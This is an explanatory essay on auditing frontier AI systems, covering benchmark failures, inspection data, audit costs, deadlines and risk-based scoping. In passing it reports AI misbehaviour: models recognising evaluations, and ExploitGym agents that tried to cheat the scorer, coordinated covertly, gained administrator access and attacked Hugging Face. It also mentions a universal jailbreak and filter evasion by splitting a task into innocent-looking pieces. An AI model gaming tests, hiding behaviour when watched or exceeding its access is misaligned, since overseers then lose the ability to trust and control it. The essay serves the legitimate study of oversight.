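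Much depends on whether such methods work. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report sets out the company's main claims, including that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. That claim gets harder to support if models get better at recognising tests, even when they pass every one.

### How benchmarks fail

Auditors often rely on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions or tasks used to compare models. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines the documentation of 26 popular benchmarks and lists 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a real decision. It also lists 196 possible remedies and introduces BenchRisk, a scoring system that gives a benchmark credit for each remedy its makers adopted.

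Reviewers calculate the risk of each kind of failure by multiplying its severity, which they estimate between 0 and 1, by its likelihood, which starts at 1 and falls with each remedy. For example, if developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, they can keep adjusting a model until it scores well. The reviewers gave this failure a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, restricts testing on demand, which they estimate cuts the likelihood by 70%. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so AILuminate gets about 0.56 points. BenchRisk adds up these points in each of five areas and converts the totals to a scale from 0 to 100.

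All 26 benchmarks had a significant weakness in at least one area. They did worst on longevity, meaning how long a benchmark stays informative once developers know about it. AILuminate scored 75 and a private version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI scored 52, but no other benchmark scored above 28, and six scored zero. Most of the low-scoring benchmarks came from academics, who publish their questions so that others can repeat the work, but published questions can end up in the training data of later models. Coverage was also poor. The makers of 16 benchmarks had done nothing to address a task defined too broadly for any set of questions to cover.

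The scores are informed guesses, because experts estimated the severities and likelihoods, and the reviewers gave credit for precautions the makers described but did not check whether those precautions worked. A member of the review team also helped create AILuminate, which scored highest. The list of failures is probably more useful to an auditor than the ranking. Before relying on a benchmark, an auditor can ask whether the developer could have seen the questions, who or what grades the answers, and how much of the risk the questions cover.

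### Checking an auditor's work from outside

Someone who wants to check an auditor can repeat the auditor's tests and see whether the results hold, provided the auditor has disclosed enough about the method. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends stating, among other details, what a test was for and what kind of user it was meant to represent. Repeating a test exactly will also repeat its mistakes, so it helps to improve the method. After publishing its system card, Anthropic applied a better cheating detector to a web-search benchmark and found 11 more cases in which Opus 4.6, working as a team of agents, had reached answers in unintended ways. When staff blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems, the model still solved eight of the 11. The check showed that these cases had barely affected the overall score,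 which fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

A second approach is to give several auditors the same evidence and see whether they agree. McGregor and colleagues had five reviewers independently decide which of 196 remedies one benchmark had adopted. The reviewers were unanimous on 117, one person dissented on 33, and they split three to two on the other 46. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.53, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is only moderate agreement on a fairly simple task, checking public documents against a list. Some disagreements came from plain errors and others from questions of judgement. If an audit's conclusion depends this much on who carried it out, readers shouldn't put much weight on any one auditor. But agreement doesn't show that auditors are right, since people with the same training and tools may all miss the same thing.

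Planting a known problem avoids this difficulty. Someone builds a model with a hidden fault, gives it to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and counts how many find it. This directly measures the chance that auditors will find a problem. When Anthropic tested its own auditing tools on deliberately misaligned models, the automated scores were not enough to distinguish some of the dangerous models from ordinary but erratic ones, so its staff had to read transcripts. The main weakness of planted problems is that they may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

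They also don't test whether an auditor would report a real fault that a paying client doesn't want reported. Checking that requires comparing the auditor's private findings with the public report, which usually takes an inspector with the power to open the auditor's files.

### What inspections of financial auditors show

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a US regulator, inspects firms that audit listed companies. Its inspectors examine the work behind selected audits from each firm. The most serious findings go into Part I.A of the inspection report, which lists audits where the firm gave its opinion without having gathered enough suitable evidence to support it.

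For the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), the share of inspected audits with such a finding was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). It rose to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The PCAOB reported much higher rates across all inspected firms, at 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors have often found that auditors lacked the evidence for their opinions, even in a mature profession with detailed standards.

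These rates measure audit quality imperfectly. The PCAOB (2026) reported findings in three of 64 Deloitte audits, but cautions that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the client's accounts are wrong. An auditor can reach the right conclusion with too little evidence, or document the work thoroughly and still miss a fraud. The rate also depends on which audits the inspectors choose. The Center for Audit Quality, the profession's own association, says in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that inspection findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm, although it treats the latest fall in rates as real progress.

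The rate also depends on how strict the inspectors are. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) gives odds of 1 in 14,000 that chance alone explains the latest fall. If the earlier improvement had continued at the same pace, the 2025 rate would have been 14% to 17%. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the board's budget. Audit firms can challenge draft findings before publication, and the post suggests that the board may have removed some at the firms' request. This is speculative, as the post acknowledges, because the process is confidential, but the post argues that a sudden transformation at all four firms is even less likely.

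Results from other firms fit both real improvement at the Big Four and special leniency towards them. BDO and Grant Thornton had rates of 34% and 33% in the same year, according to *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026). Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found fault with 66% of the brokerage firm audits they examined, so they were clearly not lenient with everyone. Seeing the draft findings would help, and according to the post, the firms may show them to their clients' audit committees.

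Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to set up a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could withdraw accreditation. The PCAOB figures suggest that such a body would need protection from pressure, or its inspection results would be hard to interpret.

Inspectors also need standards to inspect against, and some groups have begun writing them. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, an event notice for the launch of a network of independent evaluation organisations, announced a forthcoming standard for independent evaluations. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives third-party evaluators guidance on automated tests. The network's member governments include the UK, the US, Japan and Kenya. Someone still has to check whether evaluators follow such standards and decide what happens to those who don't.

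### An assessor that declined to conclude

Apollo Research's work on Claude Opus 4.6 is a hard case for the definition of audit quality. Anthropic gave Apollo an early version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. In a statement it co-wrote for the system card, Apollo said that preliminary testing had found no egregious misalignment but that the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo thought that learning much more would require substantial new experiments and a significant amount of time. It therefore gave no formal assessment and said that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

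Apollo's first problem was evaluation awareness, and the deadline mattered because Apollo needed time to find a way around it. The system card was public by 6 February, less than two weeks after Apollo received the first version.

The UK AI Security Institute saw the model mention testing in only 2.3% of interactions, while Apollo observed high levels of such remarks. The two assessors used different tests, and perhaps different early versions of the model. How often a model mentions testing evidently depends on the test, so a low rate in one assessor's tests is weak evidence that the rate will be low in another's. The institute did publish a conclusion and stated its limits. That was also reasonable, because it claimed only that it had found no sabotage in its own set of tasks.

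Apollo's audit quality looks low under the formula because it had a poor chance of finding a hidden problem, but its statement wouldn't give readers false confidence. Financial auditors in this position issue a *disclaimer of opinion*, which states that they couldn't obtain enough evidence to form a view. It makes sense to count Apollo's reporting as good and to record the shortfall under coverage, treating the risk surface as unexamined by Apollo. Anthropic also deserves some credit for publishing a statement that didn't make its model look good.

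*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that the episode should have been treated as a warning rather than a minor procedural detail. This is partly right, because Apollo's difficulty suggests that other people's reassuring tests of the same behaviour may deserve less confidence, though it doesn't suggest that the model was misaligned. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without good reason. That rule doesn't fit here because Anthropic did give access, but giving it so late had partly the same effect as refusing.

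Assessors would be tempted to publish a short favourable paragraph with little evidence behind it if they lost standing whenever they declined to reach a conclusion. But if declining had no consequences for anyone, a developer could hand over every model only two weeks before launch and still list the assessor among its outside testers. Audit reports could discourage such late access by stating who set the deadline and how much time the assessor requested.

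## What an audit costs and when coverage competes with quality

Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost about $300,000 to $600,000. An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more, and the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, might cost several million dollars a year. When they wrote, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, so they had no actual costs to compare with the highest estimates.

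An AAL-1 audit examines one system, so the hypothetical developer with six systems, each with four material changes a year, would need 24 audits a year, costing $7.2 million to $14.4 million in total. With eight systems, it would need 32 audits, costing $9.6 million to $19.2 million.

### Where the money goes

These estimates don't come with a breakdown, but published accounts of testing show what the main costs are.

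Much of an audit's cost is skilled labour, some of which goes on preparation. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes HAL, a public ranking of AI agents on nine benchmarks. Setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week until the team built shared software for HAL that cut the time to hours.

Auditors sometimes also need a human baseline, a measurement of how well people do the same task. Without one, they can't easily tell whether a model hacks as well as a professional. RE-Bench, METR's test of skill at AI research engineering, draws on 71 attempts by human experts, each limited to eight hours. That is at most 568 hours of work, or $56,800 at an assumed $100 an hour. Running one AI system through the same tasks costs $140 to $840 in hardware. Later audits can reuse a baseline, so the cost per audit falls until the tasks become too easy for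 models and someone has to recruit experts again.

Secure access costs money too. Brundage and colleagues suggest monitored devices, work on the company's premises, and isolated test environments that prevent secrets from leaking and keep the company from watching the tests. Some of this technology is immature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both sides' secrets during an evaluation, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

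An audit also takes time from the company's own staff. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, raw chains of thought, a setup guide for outside assessors and updated answers to a questionnaire. Its communications and legal staff then had to review and approve METR's post. An auditor's invoice wouldn't include this work, which falls to people who may be busy preparing a launch.

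### What it costs to run the tests

Computing is the easiest cost to measure. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 task attempts by agents built on nine models, or less than $2 per attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a similar total of about $46,000 for 242 agent runs, with a median of roughly $800 to put one agent through eight benchmarks. Its costs come from HAL's records, so the two totals aren't independent.

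*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found that HAL had counted some model calls twice in those records. The reported cost was exactly double in 70 of the 134 runs with logs, and 36.5% too high overall across the 133 runs that Liu could check. If the $40,000 total is inflated by the same proportion, the true figure is about $29,000.

Liu also found a more serious error in HAL's scores. On a customer-service benchmark, HAL's general-purpose agent often ended conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grading program. The program graded only 51% of the agent's attempts, and HAL recorded the rest as failures. Grading them all raised the agent's accuracy from 30% to 43% on the tasks Liu compared and closed a 13-point gap with an agent built for that benchmark. Liu found the errors in a few days from published files, without running a model. HAL's maintainers confirmed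 them and added warnings to the site. Even when a test costs very little to run, somebody has to spend time checking that it measured what it was supposed to.

Harder tests cost far more. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a Hugging Face community article, compiled the cost of running one AI system once on various benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
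| TAU-bench Airline | Handle airline customers' requests | $0.31–$180 |
| GAIA | Answer questions that need web searches and reasoning | $7.80–$2,829 |
| RE-Bench | Seven research engineering tasks | $140–$840, hardware only |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduce 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

The first two rows come from HAL and predate Liu's correction, so some of those figures may be twice the true cost. The last two come from runs with OpenAI's o1 models, which are now old. Repeating the tests multiplies all of these costs. Hugging Face calculates that running every HAL test eight times, to see how consistently agents perform, would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

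Testers also have to let a model work for long enough. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes tests with different limits on *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The institute estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could reliably complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to 14 hours. An auditor who used the lower limit would have seriously underestimated the danger.

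The institute also found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a fair test becomes more expensive as models take on longer tasks. This doesn't apply to every subject, since extra compute made no difference on a health benchmark once models had used their normal budget.

*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests that thorough and timely evaluation could cost millions of dollars a year, while any given ability soon becomes cheaper to run. An auditor could save money by waiting to test an ability, but by then criminals could also afford to use it.

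### How long assessors get before a release

Time before a launch can be scarcer than money. The EU's Code of Practice says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most testing methods and serious risks, and AEF-1, a 2025 standard, says the same minimum is often necessary for substantially new systems. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* compares these figures with what companies have disclosed. Google DeepMind, for example, gave outside testers "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024. Among recent models, GPT-5, from August 2025, apparently had the longest documented access period.

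Several assessors have had much less time. Apollo Research had at most ten business days to assess Claude Opus 4.6, half the period in the EU code, and the UK AI Security Institute had three.

A short test can be enough to find a flaw. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the institute's experts needed only six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked across many kinds of dangerous request. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version of the safeguards. One successful attack shows that a safeguard fails, but testers must try many attacks on the repaired version to show that the repair works, and that version may not exist until just before launch.

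### Three investigators and 70,000 messages

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much evidence a single incident can produce. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August investigating it, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer, and some found they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of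 them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

The investigators had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 years of full-time work to read them all once. The investigators gave most of the reading to other AI agents, which used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. That sum alone is within the estimated price range of an entire AAL-1 audit.

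These AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that other errors remain.

Extra time improved the work. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and eventually provided a much larger set. The investigators learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was an agent's name and not a stage of a project, so a report written after two days would have got a central part of the story wrong.

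By the end, the investigators could trace most of the activity. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript behind each one, and concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. They still couldn't establish several things:

- whether any agent had successfully erased or altered records, since some agents had gained administrator access by the day before OpenAI copied the messages;
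- why many of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July;
- how the main model behaved under other conditions, because OpenAI had shut it down and they could not question it;
- whether the AI readers had deliberately misled them, since those readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident.

The agreement with OpenAI also excluded questions about how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. The Decoder reports that METR believes a full investigation of such questions could take weeks or months.

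OpenAI could also redact confidential information from the report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR stood by its conclusions but admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some drafting decisions. Still, the report describes its weaknesses in enough detail for readers to judge how far to trust each finding.

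### The argument that coverage and quality compete

The case for a conflict between coverage and quality has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The number of risk surfaces grows as companies add systems and models gain abilities.
2. Examining a surface to a given standard takes some minimum effort.
3. Money, experts and time before release grow more slowly than the number of surfaces.
4. Auditors must therefore leave more surfaces unexamined or examine each one less well.

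Audit work may grow more slowly than the number of surfaces, because the same evidence can cover several of them. But shared evidence may not show how systems interact. A study of a single ExploitGym agent would probably not have revealed that hundreds of them could organise an attack through a shared package store.

The minimum effort can also fall. HAL's software cut weeks of preparation to hours, and researchers have shortened some question-and-answer benchmarks, cutting their cost by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping models in nearly the same order. But Hugging Face reports that shortening agent benchmarks cuts their cost only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Ranking models is also easier than finding a rare dangerous failure, which a shortened test may miss. The UK AI Security Institute's results suggest that testing the newest models needs more computing per task, which offsets some of the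 savings. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to reduce costs but think auditors may need to spend the savings on more thorough tests as risks increase.

The claim about money and experts is the easiest to dispute. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, so a developer could probably afford $14.4 million a year for audits. Embedded evaluators now stay for weeks or months, and OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 went through its "most extensive evaluation period yet" before general release, though this describes its whole testing programme and doesn't show that outsiders got more time. But even with more money, experienced auditors take years to train, and funding from the company under audit can compromise their independence. The premise is plausible for the next few years, but it compares two rates of growth, and there is little good data on either.

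Even if all three premises hold, auditors can protect quality by claiming less, although readers get less confidence for the money spent. Auditors can also cut waste before anything useful. Hugging Face points out that developers, academics, auditors and journalists often pay for nearly the same test runs because nobody shares detailed results. So coverage and quality compete when the budget and methods are fixed, and the conflict eases if the budget grows or the methods improve.

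### A worked example of the trade-off

A simple curve shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that the chance of detecting a serious problem on a surface after *t* weeks of one auditor's work is

chance of detection = 1 − exp(−0.5*t*).

Under this formula, auditors have about a 39% chance each week of finding any given problem they haven't yet found. The chance of having found it is 39% after one week, 78% after three and 95% after six. Later weeks add less because fewer problems are left to find.

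The invented developer started with 96 examinations a year. At three weeks each, they take 288 auditor-weeks and detect 78% of serious problems. When the developer grows and needs 160 examinations, the same budget allows 1.8 weeks for each, and detection falls to 59%. Keeping detection at 78% would take 480 auditor-weeks, two thirds more than the original budget.

This also makes a clean result weaker evidence that a surface has no serious problem. If one surface in five has a serious problem and auditors never raise false alarms, finding nothing in three weeks lowers the chance of a problem from 20% to about 5%. Finding nothing in 1.8 weeks lowers it only to about 9%.

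The auditors could instead protect quality by spending three weeks on each of 96 examinations and skipping the other 64. If problems are spread evenly across all 160, the auditors would find 78% of the problems in the 60% of examinations they do, or about 47% of the total. Doing all 160 less thoroughly would find 59%, so it looks like the better choice.

But the formula assumes that an auditor starts finding problems immediately. If the first week of every examination goes on preparation, as it could for HAL's benchmarks before the shared software, an auditor would detect 63% of a surface's problems in three weeks but only 33% in 1.8 weeks. Examining 96 surfaces for three weeks each would then find about 38% of all problems, which is now better than the 33% found by examining all 160 for 1.8 weeks each. Whether auditors should favour coverage or depth therefore depends partly on how long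 preparation takes, and shared tools can shorten it enough to make wide coverage worthwhile.

The curve is only an illustration, and its rate of 0.5 is an assumption, not drawn from audit data. Real problems vary in how hard they are to find. Some stay hidden however long the auditor works, because the company hasn't given the necessary access. For example, more weeks at OpenAI would not have let METR's team question a model that OpenAI had shut down.

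### Does a heavier workload lower quality?

Auditors might respond to a heavier workload by working more efficiently, so it is worth looking at fields where researchers have measured what happens.

In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2020) compared thousands of US food-safety inspections made at different points in an inspector's day, adjusting for other differences between them. Inspectors recorded roughly 3% fewer violations with each successive inspection of the day, and roughly 5% fewer when a visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time. The kitchens visited later were presumably no cleaner, so the inspectors were probably overlooking violations or letting them go. Inspectors also recorded more violations after visiting a place with poor results, which suggests that their strictness depended on recent experience as well as tiredness.

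The evidence from financial auditing is less direct. López and Peters (2012), in *The Effect of Workload Compression on Audit Quality*, compared companies whose auditors had many clients with the same year-end to companies whose auditors had a more even workload. The first group's accounts showed more signs of manipulated profits, such as unusual accounting adjustments and earnings that only just met a target. However, companies can also make unusual adjustments for honest reasons.

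Auditors think overwork lowers the quality of their audits. Persellin, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Auditor Perceptions of Audit Workloads, Audit Quality, and Job Satisfaction*, surveyed more than 700 of them. On average, they worked five hours a week past the point where they believed quality began to suffer, and often 20 hours past it at the busiest time of year. The survey measures opinions, and auditors who feel overworked have a reason to say that overwork harms their work.

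The food-safety study is the strongest of the three because it counts recorded violations, but a kitchen inspection is a short visit with a checklist. An AI audit takes weeks, and its auditors often have to work out what to look for. Time pressure could do more harm in an AI audit, since exploratory work is easy to cut without anyone noticing. AI auditors could test this by recording the hours they spend on each surface and planting known problems in both rushed and unhurried audits.

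## Choosing which risks to examine in depth

When auditors can't examine every surface properly, they can use a *risk-based scope*, concentrating on the surfaces where a serious problem is most likely or would do the most damage and giving the others a lighter check or none. Financial auditors plan their work this way. They first decide how large an error has to be to matter, then estimate how likely such an error is to go undetected.

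### How large a problem has to be

*Materiality* is the threshold above which an error, a problem or a change matters to the people who rely on an audit. The PCAOB's US auditing standard on materiality, *AS 2105*, takes its definition from the Supreme Court. Roughly, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would quite likely have seen it as significantly changing the "total mix" of available information. For a large company, an invented customer who accounts for a tenth of sales is material, but a few hundred dollars missing from petty cash isn't.

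Financial auditors express this threshold as a sum of money. In an example from the PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, an auditor can tolerate up to $50,000 of errors in an account worth $1 million. If the auditor estimates from a sample that errors total $10,000, they can be fairly confident that the true total is within the limit. If the estimate is close to $50,000, the true total could easily be over it.

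AI auditors have no common unit like this. An insurer cares about failures that lead to expensive claims, while a parent cares about whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, and no single number measures both. Small faults are also harder to add up. An accountant can total a hundred small errors to see whether they matter together, but two AI features that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, as with the assistant that both reads web pages and sends email. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus even on how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a new audit.

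Until there is an agreed standard for which findings are material, auditors could write down a threshold for each surface before they start testing. For a coding agent, they might count a method as material if it gets working attack code out of the agent more than once in a hundred attempts. The number would be debatable, and writing it down would let readers challenge it.

### The audit risk model

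*Audit risk* is the chance that an auditor approves accounts that are materially wrong. PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) breaks it down into three risks:

- *inherent risk*, the chance that a material error arises in the first place, ignoring the company's own checks;
- *control risk*, the chance that the company's checks fail to prevent or catch the error in time;
- *detection risk*, the chance that the auditor's procedures miss a material error that is there.

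The PCAOB gives no formula for combining them. TSCPA's *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement*, from a Texas accountants' society, treats the combined risk of an error as the product of inherent and control risk, and textbooks usually multiply all three:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

Suppose an auditor is checking a fast-growing company's sales figures. Inherent risk is 60% and control risk is 50%, so the chance that the figures contain a material error before the audit is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. To keep audit risk at 5%, the auditor can accept a detection risk of 0.05 ÷ 0.3, or about 17%. The company's rent payments are simpler, with an inherent risk of 20% and the same control risk. Their chance of containing a material error is 10%, so the auditor can accept a detection risk of 50%.

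The auditor can assess the first two risks but can't change them, so they adjust the amount of testing. On the detection curve used earlier, where each week of work finds about 39% of the remaining problems, the sales figures would need 3.6 weeks of testing and the rent payments 1.4. Checking the company's controls can save time. An auditor who assumed the controls on sales were useless would have to set control risk at 100% and spend five weeks on the sales figures instead of 3.6.

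For an AI company's coding agent, inherent risk might be the chance that the model would seriously help an attacker if nothing stopped it. Control risk would be the chance that the company's filters, monitoring and staff fail to prevent this, and detection risk would be the chance that the auditor doesn't notice that failure.

Inherent risk is the hardest to estimate. Accountants can draw on decades of accounts from thousands of companies, but each frontier model is new. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* attributes the lack of stable scientific consensus to the pace of change. Tests can show some of a model's capabilities, but not how many people will try to misuse it or how much damage they would cause.

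Auditors can measure part of the control risk by attacking the safeguards and counting how often the safeguards fail. But that failure rate applies only to the attacks they tried, and someone may later invent a better one. Planting problems for auditors to find can give a rough estimate of detection risk.

Multiplying the risks is also valid only if detection risk means the chance that auditors miss an error *that the company's own checks have already missed*. Suppose auditors miss 20% of ordinary problems, but 80% of the problems caused by a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. That model has probably passed the company's tests too, so many of the problems left for the auditors to find will be of this kind. If all of them were, audit risk would be four times what the auditors calculated using the 20% figure. For now, the formula is more useful as a list of questions to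 ask about each surface than as a calculation.

### Dividing 12 weeks among four surfaces

The model also has no term for how bad a problem would be. To divide time between surfaces, auditors need to estimate *expected harm*, which is the chance of a serious problem multiplied by the damage it would do if nobody found it.

In a hypothetical audit, an auditor has 12 weeks to examine four surfaces with expected harms of 40, 20, 10 and 5 in arbitrary units, and the company fixes whatever the auditor finds. If the auditor spends three weeks on each surface, they miss about 22% of the problems on each, which leaves about 16.7 of the 75 units of harm.

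The auditor can do better by moving time to the surface where the next hour would prevent the most harm, until an extra hour would prevent the same amount of harm on every surface. The four surfaces then get about 5.1, 3.7, 2.3 and 0.9 weeks. About 3.2 units of harm remain on each, for a total of 12.6.

But the auditor may have the ranking wrong. If the surface that looked smallest is really the largest, and vice versa, the most dangerous surface gets 0.9 weeks and the least dangerous gets 5.1. The auditor then misses about 32 units with the split that looked best.

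| Split | Weeks per surface | Harm missed if the ranking is right | Harm missed if largest and smallest are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| "Best" | 5.1, 3.7, 2.3, 0.9 | 12.6 | 32.0 |
| Halfway between | 4.0, 3.3, 2.7, 2.0 | 13.6 | 22.1 |

Compared with dividing the time equally, following a correct ranking reduces the missed harm by about a quarter, but following a badly wrong one nearly doubles it. The auditor would do better to divide the time equally if the chance that the ranking is wrong in this way is more than about one in five.

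Smaller ranking mistakes matter less. An auditor who confuses the two largest surfaces misses 14.2 units, which is better than equal time. One who confuses the surfaces worth 40 and 10 misses 19.7, which is worse than equal time. So the auditor needs to avoid putting a major risk near the bottom, but doesn't need a precise ranking.

The halfway split gets about three quarters of the possible gain and does much less damage when the ranking is wrong. It is the best of the three splits if the chance of swapping the largest and smallest risks is between about 9% and 37%, which seems a sensible range to plan for because nobody can estimate inherent risk for AI well. Auditors should generally spend more time on what look like the larger risks, but the difference should be much smaller than in the calculated optimum. The case for caution is stronger if every examination also needs a week of preparation,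 because a surface given 0.9 weeks would not be examined at all.

### Different assurance for different risks

Auditors can narrow an audit by seeking more confidence about some risks than others. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lower assurance levels may be enough where a mistaken audit would do less damage. They would use higher levels for the risks that worry people most, or where a company has strong reasons to cut corners. An auditor might spend only a few weeks on fraud but months on biological weapons and the security of the model's weights, repeating the company's tests and reading its decision records.

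The PCAOB tells financial auditors to examine individually any item that could exceed the tolerable error on its own, and to sample the rest. By the same reasoning, an AI auditor would examine every surface where a single failure could be catastrophic and rely on lighter checks elsewhere.

When an audit examines some risks in more depth than others, readers may remember only the most impressive part. A company could truthfully advertise that its model "passed a months-long independent audit" even if the auditors spent those months on weapons and only an afternoon on mental health. The audit report therefore needs to give a separate assurance level for each risk in its conclusion, since few customers will look for it in an appendix.

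Choosing a risk's level can also be circular, because auditors at the lowest level take so much on trust. If they put a risk there because the company described it as small, and then find nothing, they learn very little about whether the company was right.

### Testing what a safety case depends on

Auditors can also narrow the work within a single surface by using the company's *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case shows which claims the company relies on, so the auditor can concentrate on those.

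Take a coding agent whose developer argues that releasing it won't noticeably increase serious cyberattacks. The argument might run like this:

1. The model can help with serious attacks if nothing stops it.
2. A filter blocks 90% of attempts to get such help.
3. Staff who monitor customers' accounts catch 80% of the attempts that get past the filter.
4. Nobody can steal the model and run it without these protections.

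An auditor has little reason to spend weeks measuring the model's hacking ability, because the developer already concedes it. The auditor should spend that time on the filter, the monitoring and the security of the weights. If the developer had instead argued that the model was too weak to help attackers, the hacking tests would be the most important part of the audit.

Auditors can test the argument by removing each claim in turn and checking whether the conclusion still holds. If the filter and the monitoring both work as described, 2% of attempts succeed (10% × 20%). If the monitoring fails, 10% succeed, and if the filter fails, perhaps 20% do. If thieves can copy the weights, these figures no longer apply, so the security claim deserves close attention even though it takes up only one line of the argument.

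The 2% figure also depends on an assumption the developer hasn't listed, that monitoring works equally well on attempts that fool the filter. An attacker who splits a job into innocent-looking pieces might get past both. In the worst case, everything that gets past the filter also gets past monitoring, and 10% of attempts succeed. An auditor who tested the filter and the monitoring separately could confirm both claims without discovering that the same attempts get past both.

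Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to test more than the critical claims. At the second assurance level, AAL-2, auditors would verify most or all of a safety case, and at AAL-3 they would verify every material part directly. Brundage and colleagues also call for research into safety cases that cover a whole company, because a case for one product can omit the riskiest things the company does.

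The main weakness of this approach is that the safety case can omit risks, because the developer writes it and decides which dangers to argue about. If the developer never considered that its agent might attack other companies during a test, the safety case will contain no claim about this for the auditor to check. Somebody therefore has to look for missing risks before the auditor starts testing the claims.

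### When the EU code requires outside evaluators

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a version of the same principle. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to test a safeguard more broadly and deeply the more their case for acceptable risk depends on it. They also agree to tell the EU's AI Office the foreseeable conditions under which that case would no longer hold. Those conditions would make a good starting list for an auditor.

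Before releasing one of the most capable models, a company has to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must involve qualified independent evaluators as well as its own staff, with two exceptions.

The company can go ahead without outsiders if it searched early but failed to appoint any qualified ones. A public call open for 20 business days is one example of an acceptable search. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

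The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already on record. The earlier model can serve as a reference if it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result, or if it was on the market before the code's publication in July 2025. The company must also know the earlier model well and have no other good reason to doubt its safety. The new model then qualifies if it meets three conditions:

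- the company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen;
- the model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from differences too small to increase the risk materially;
- there are no known differences, for example in design, abilities or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

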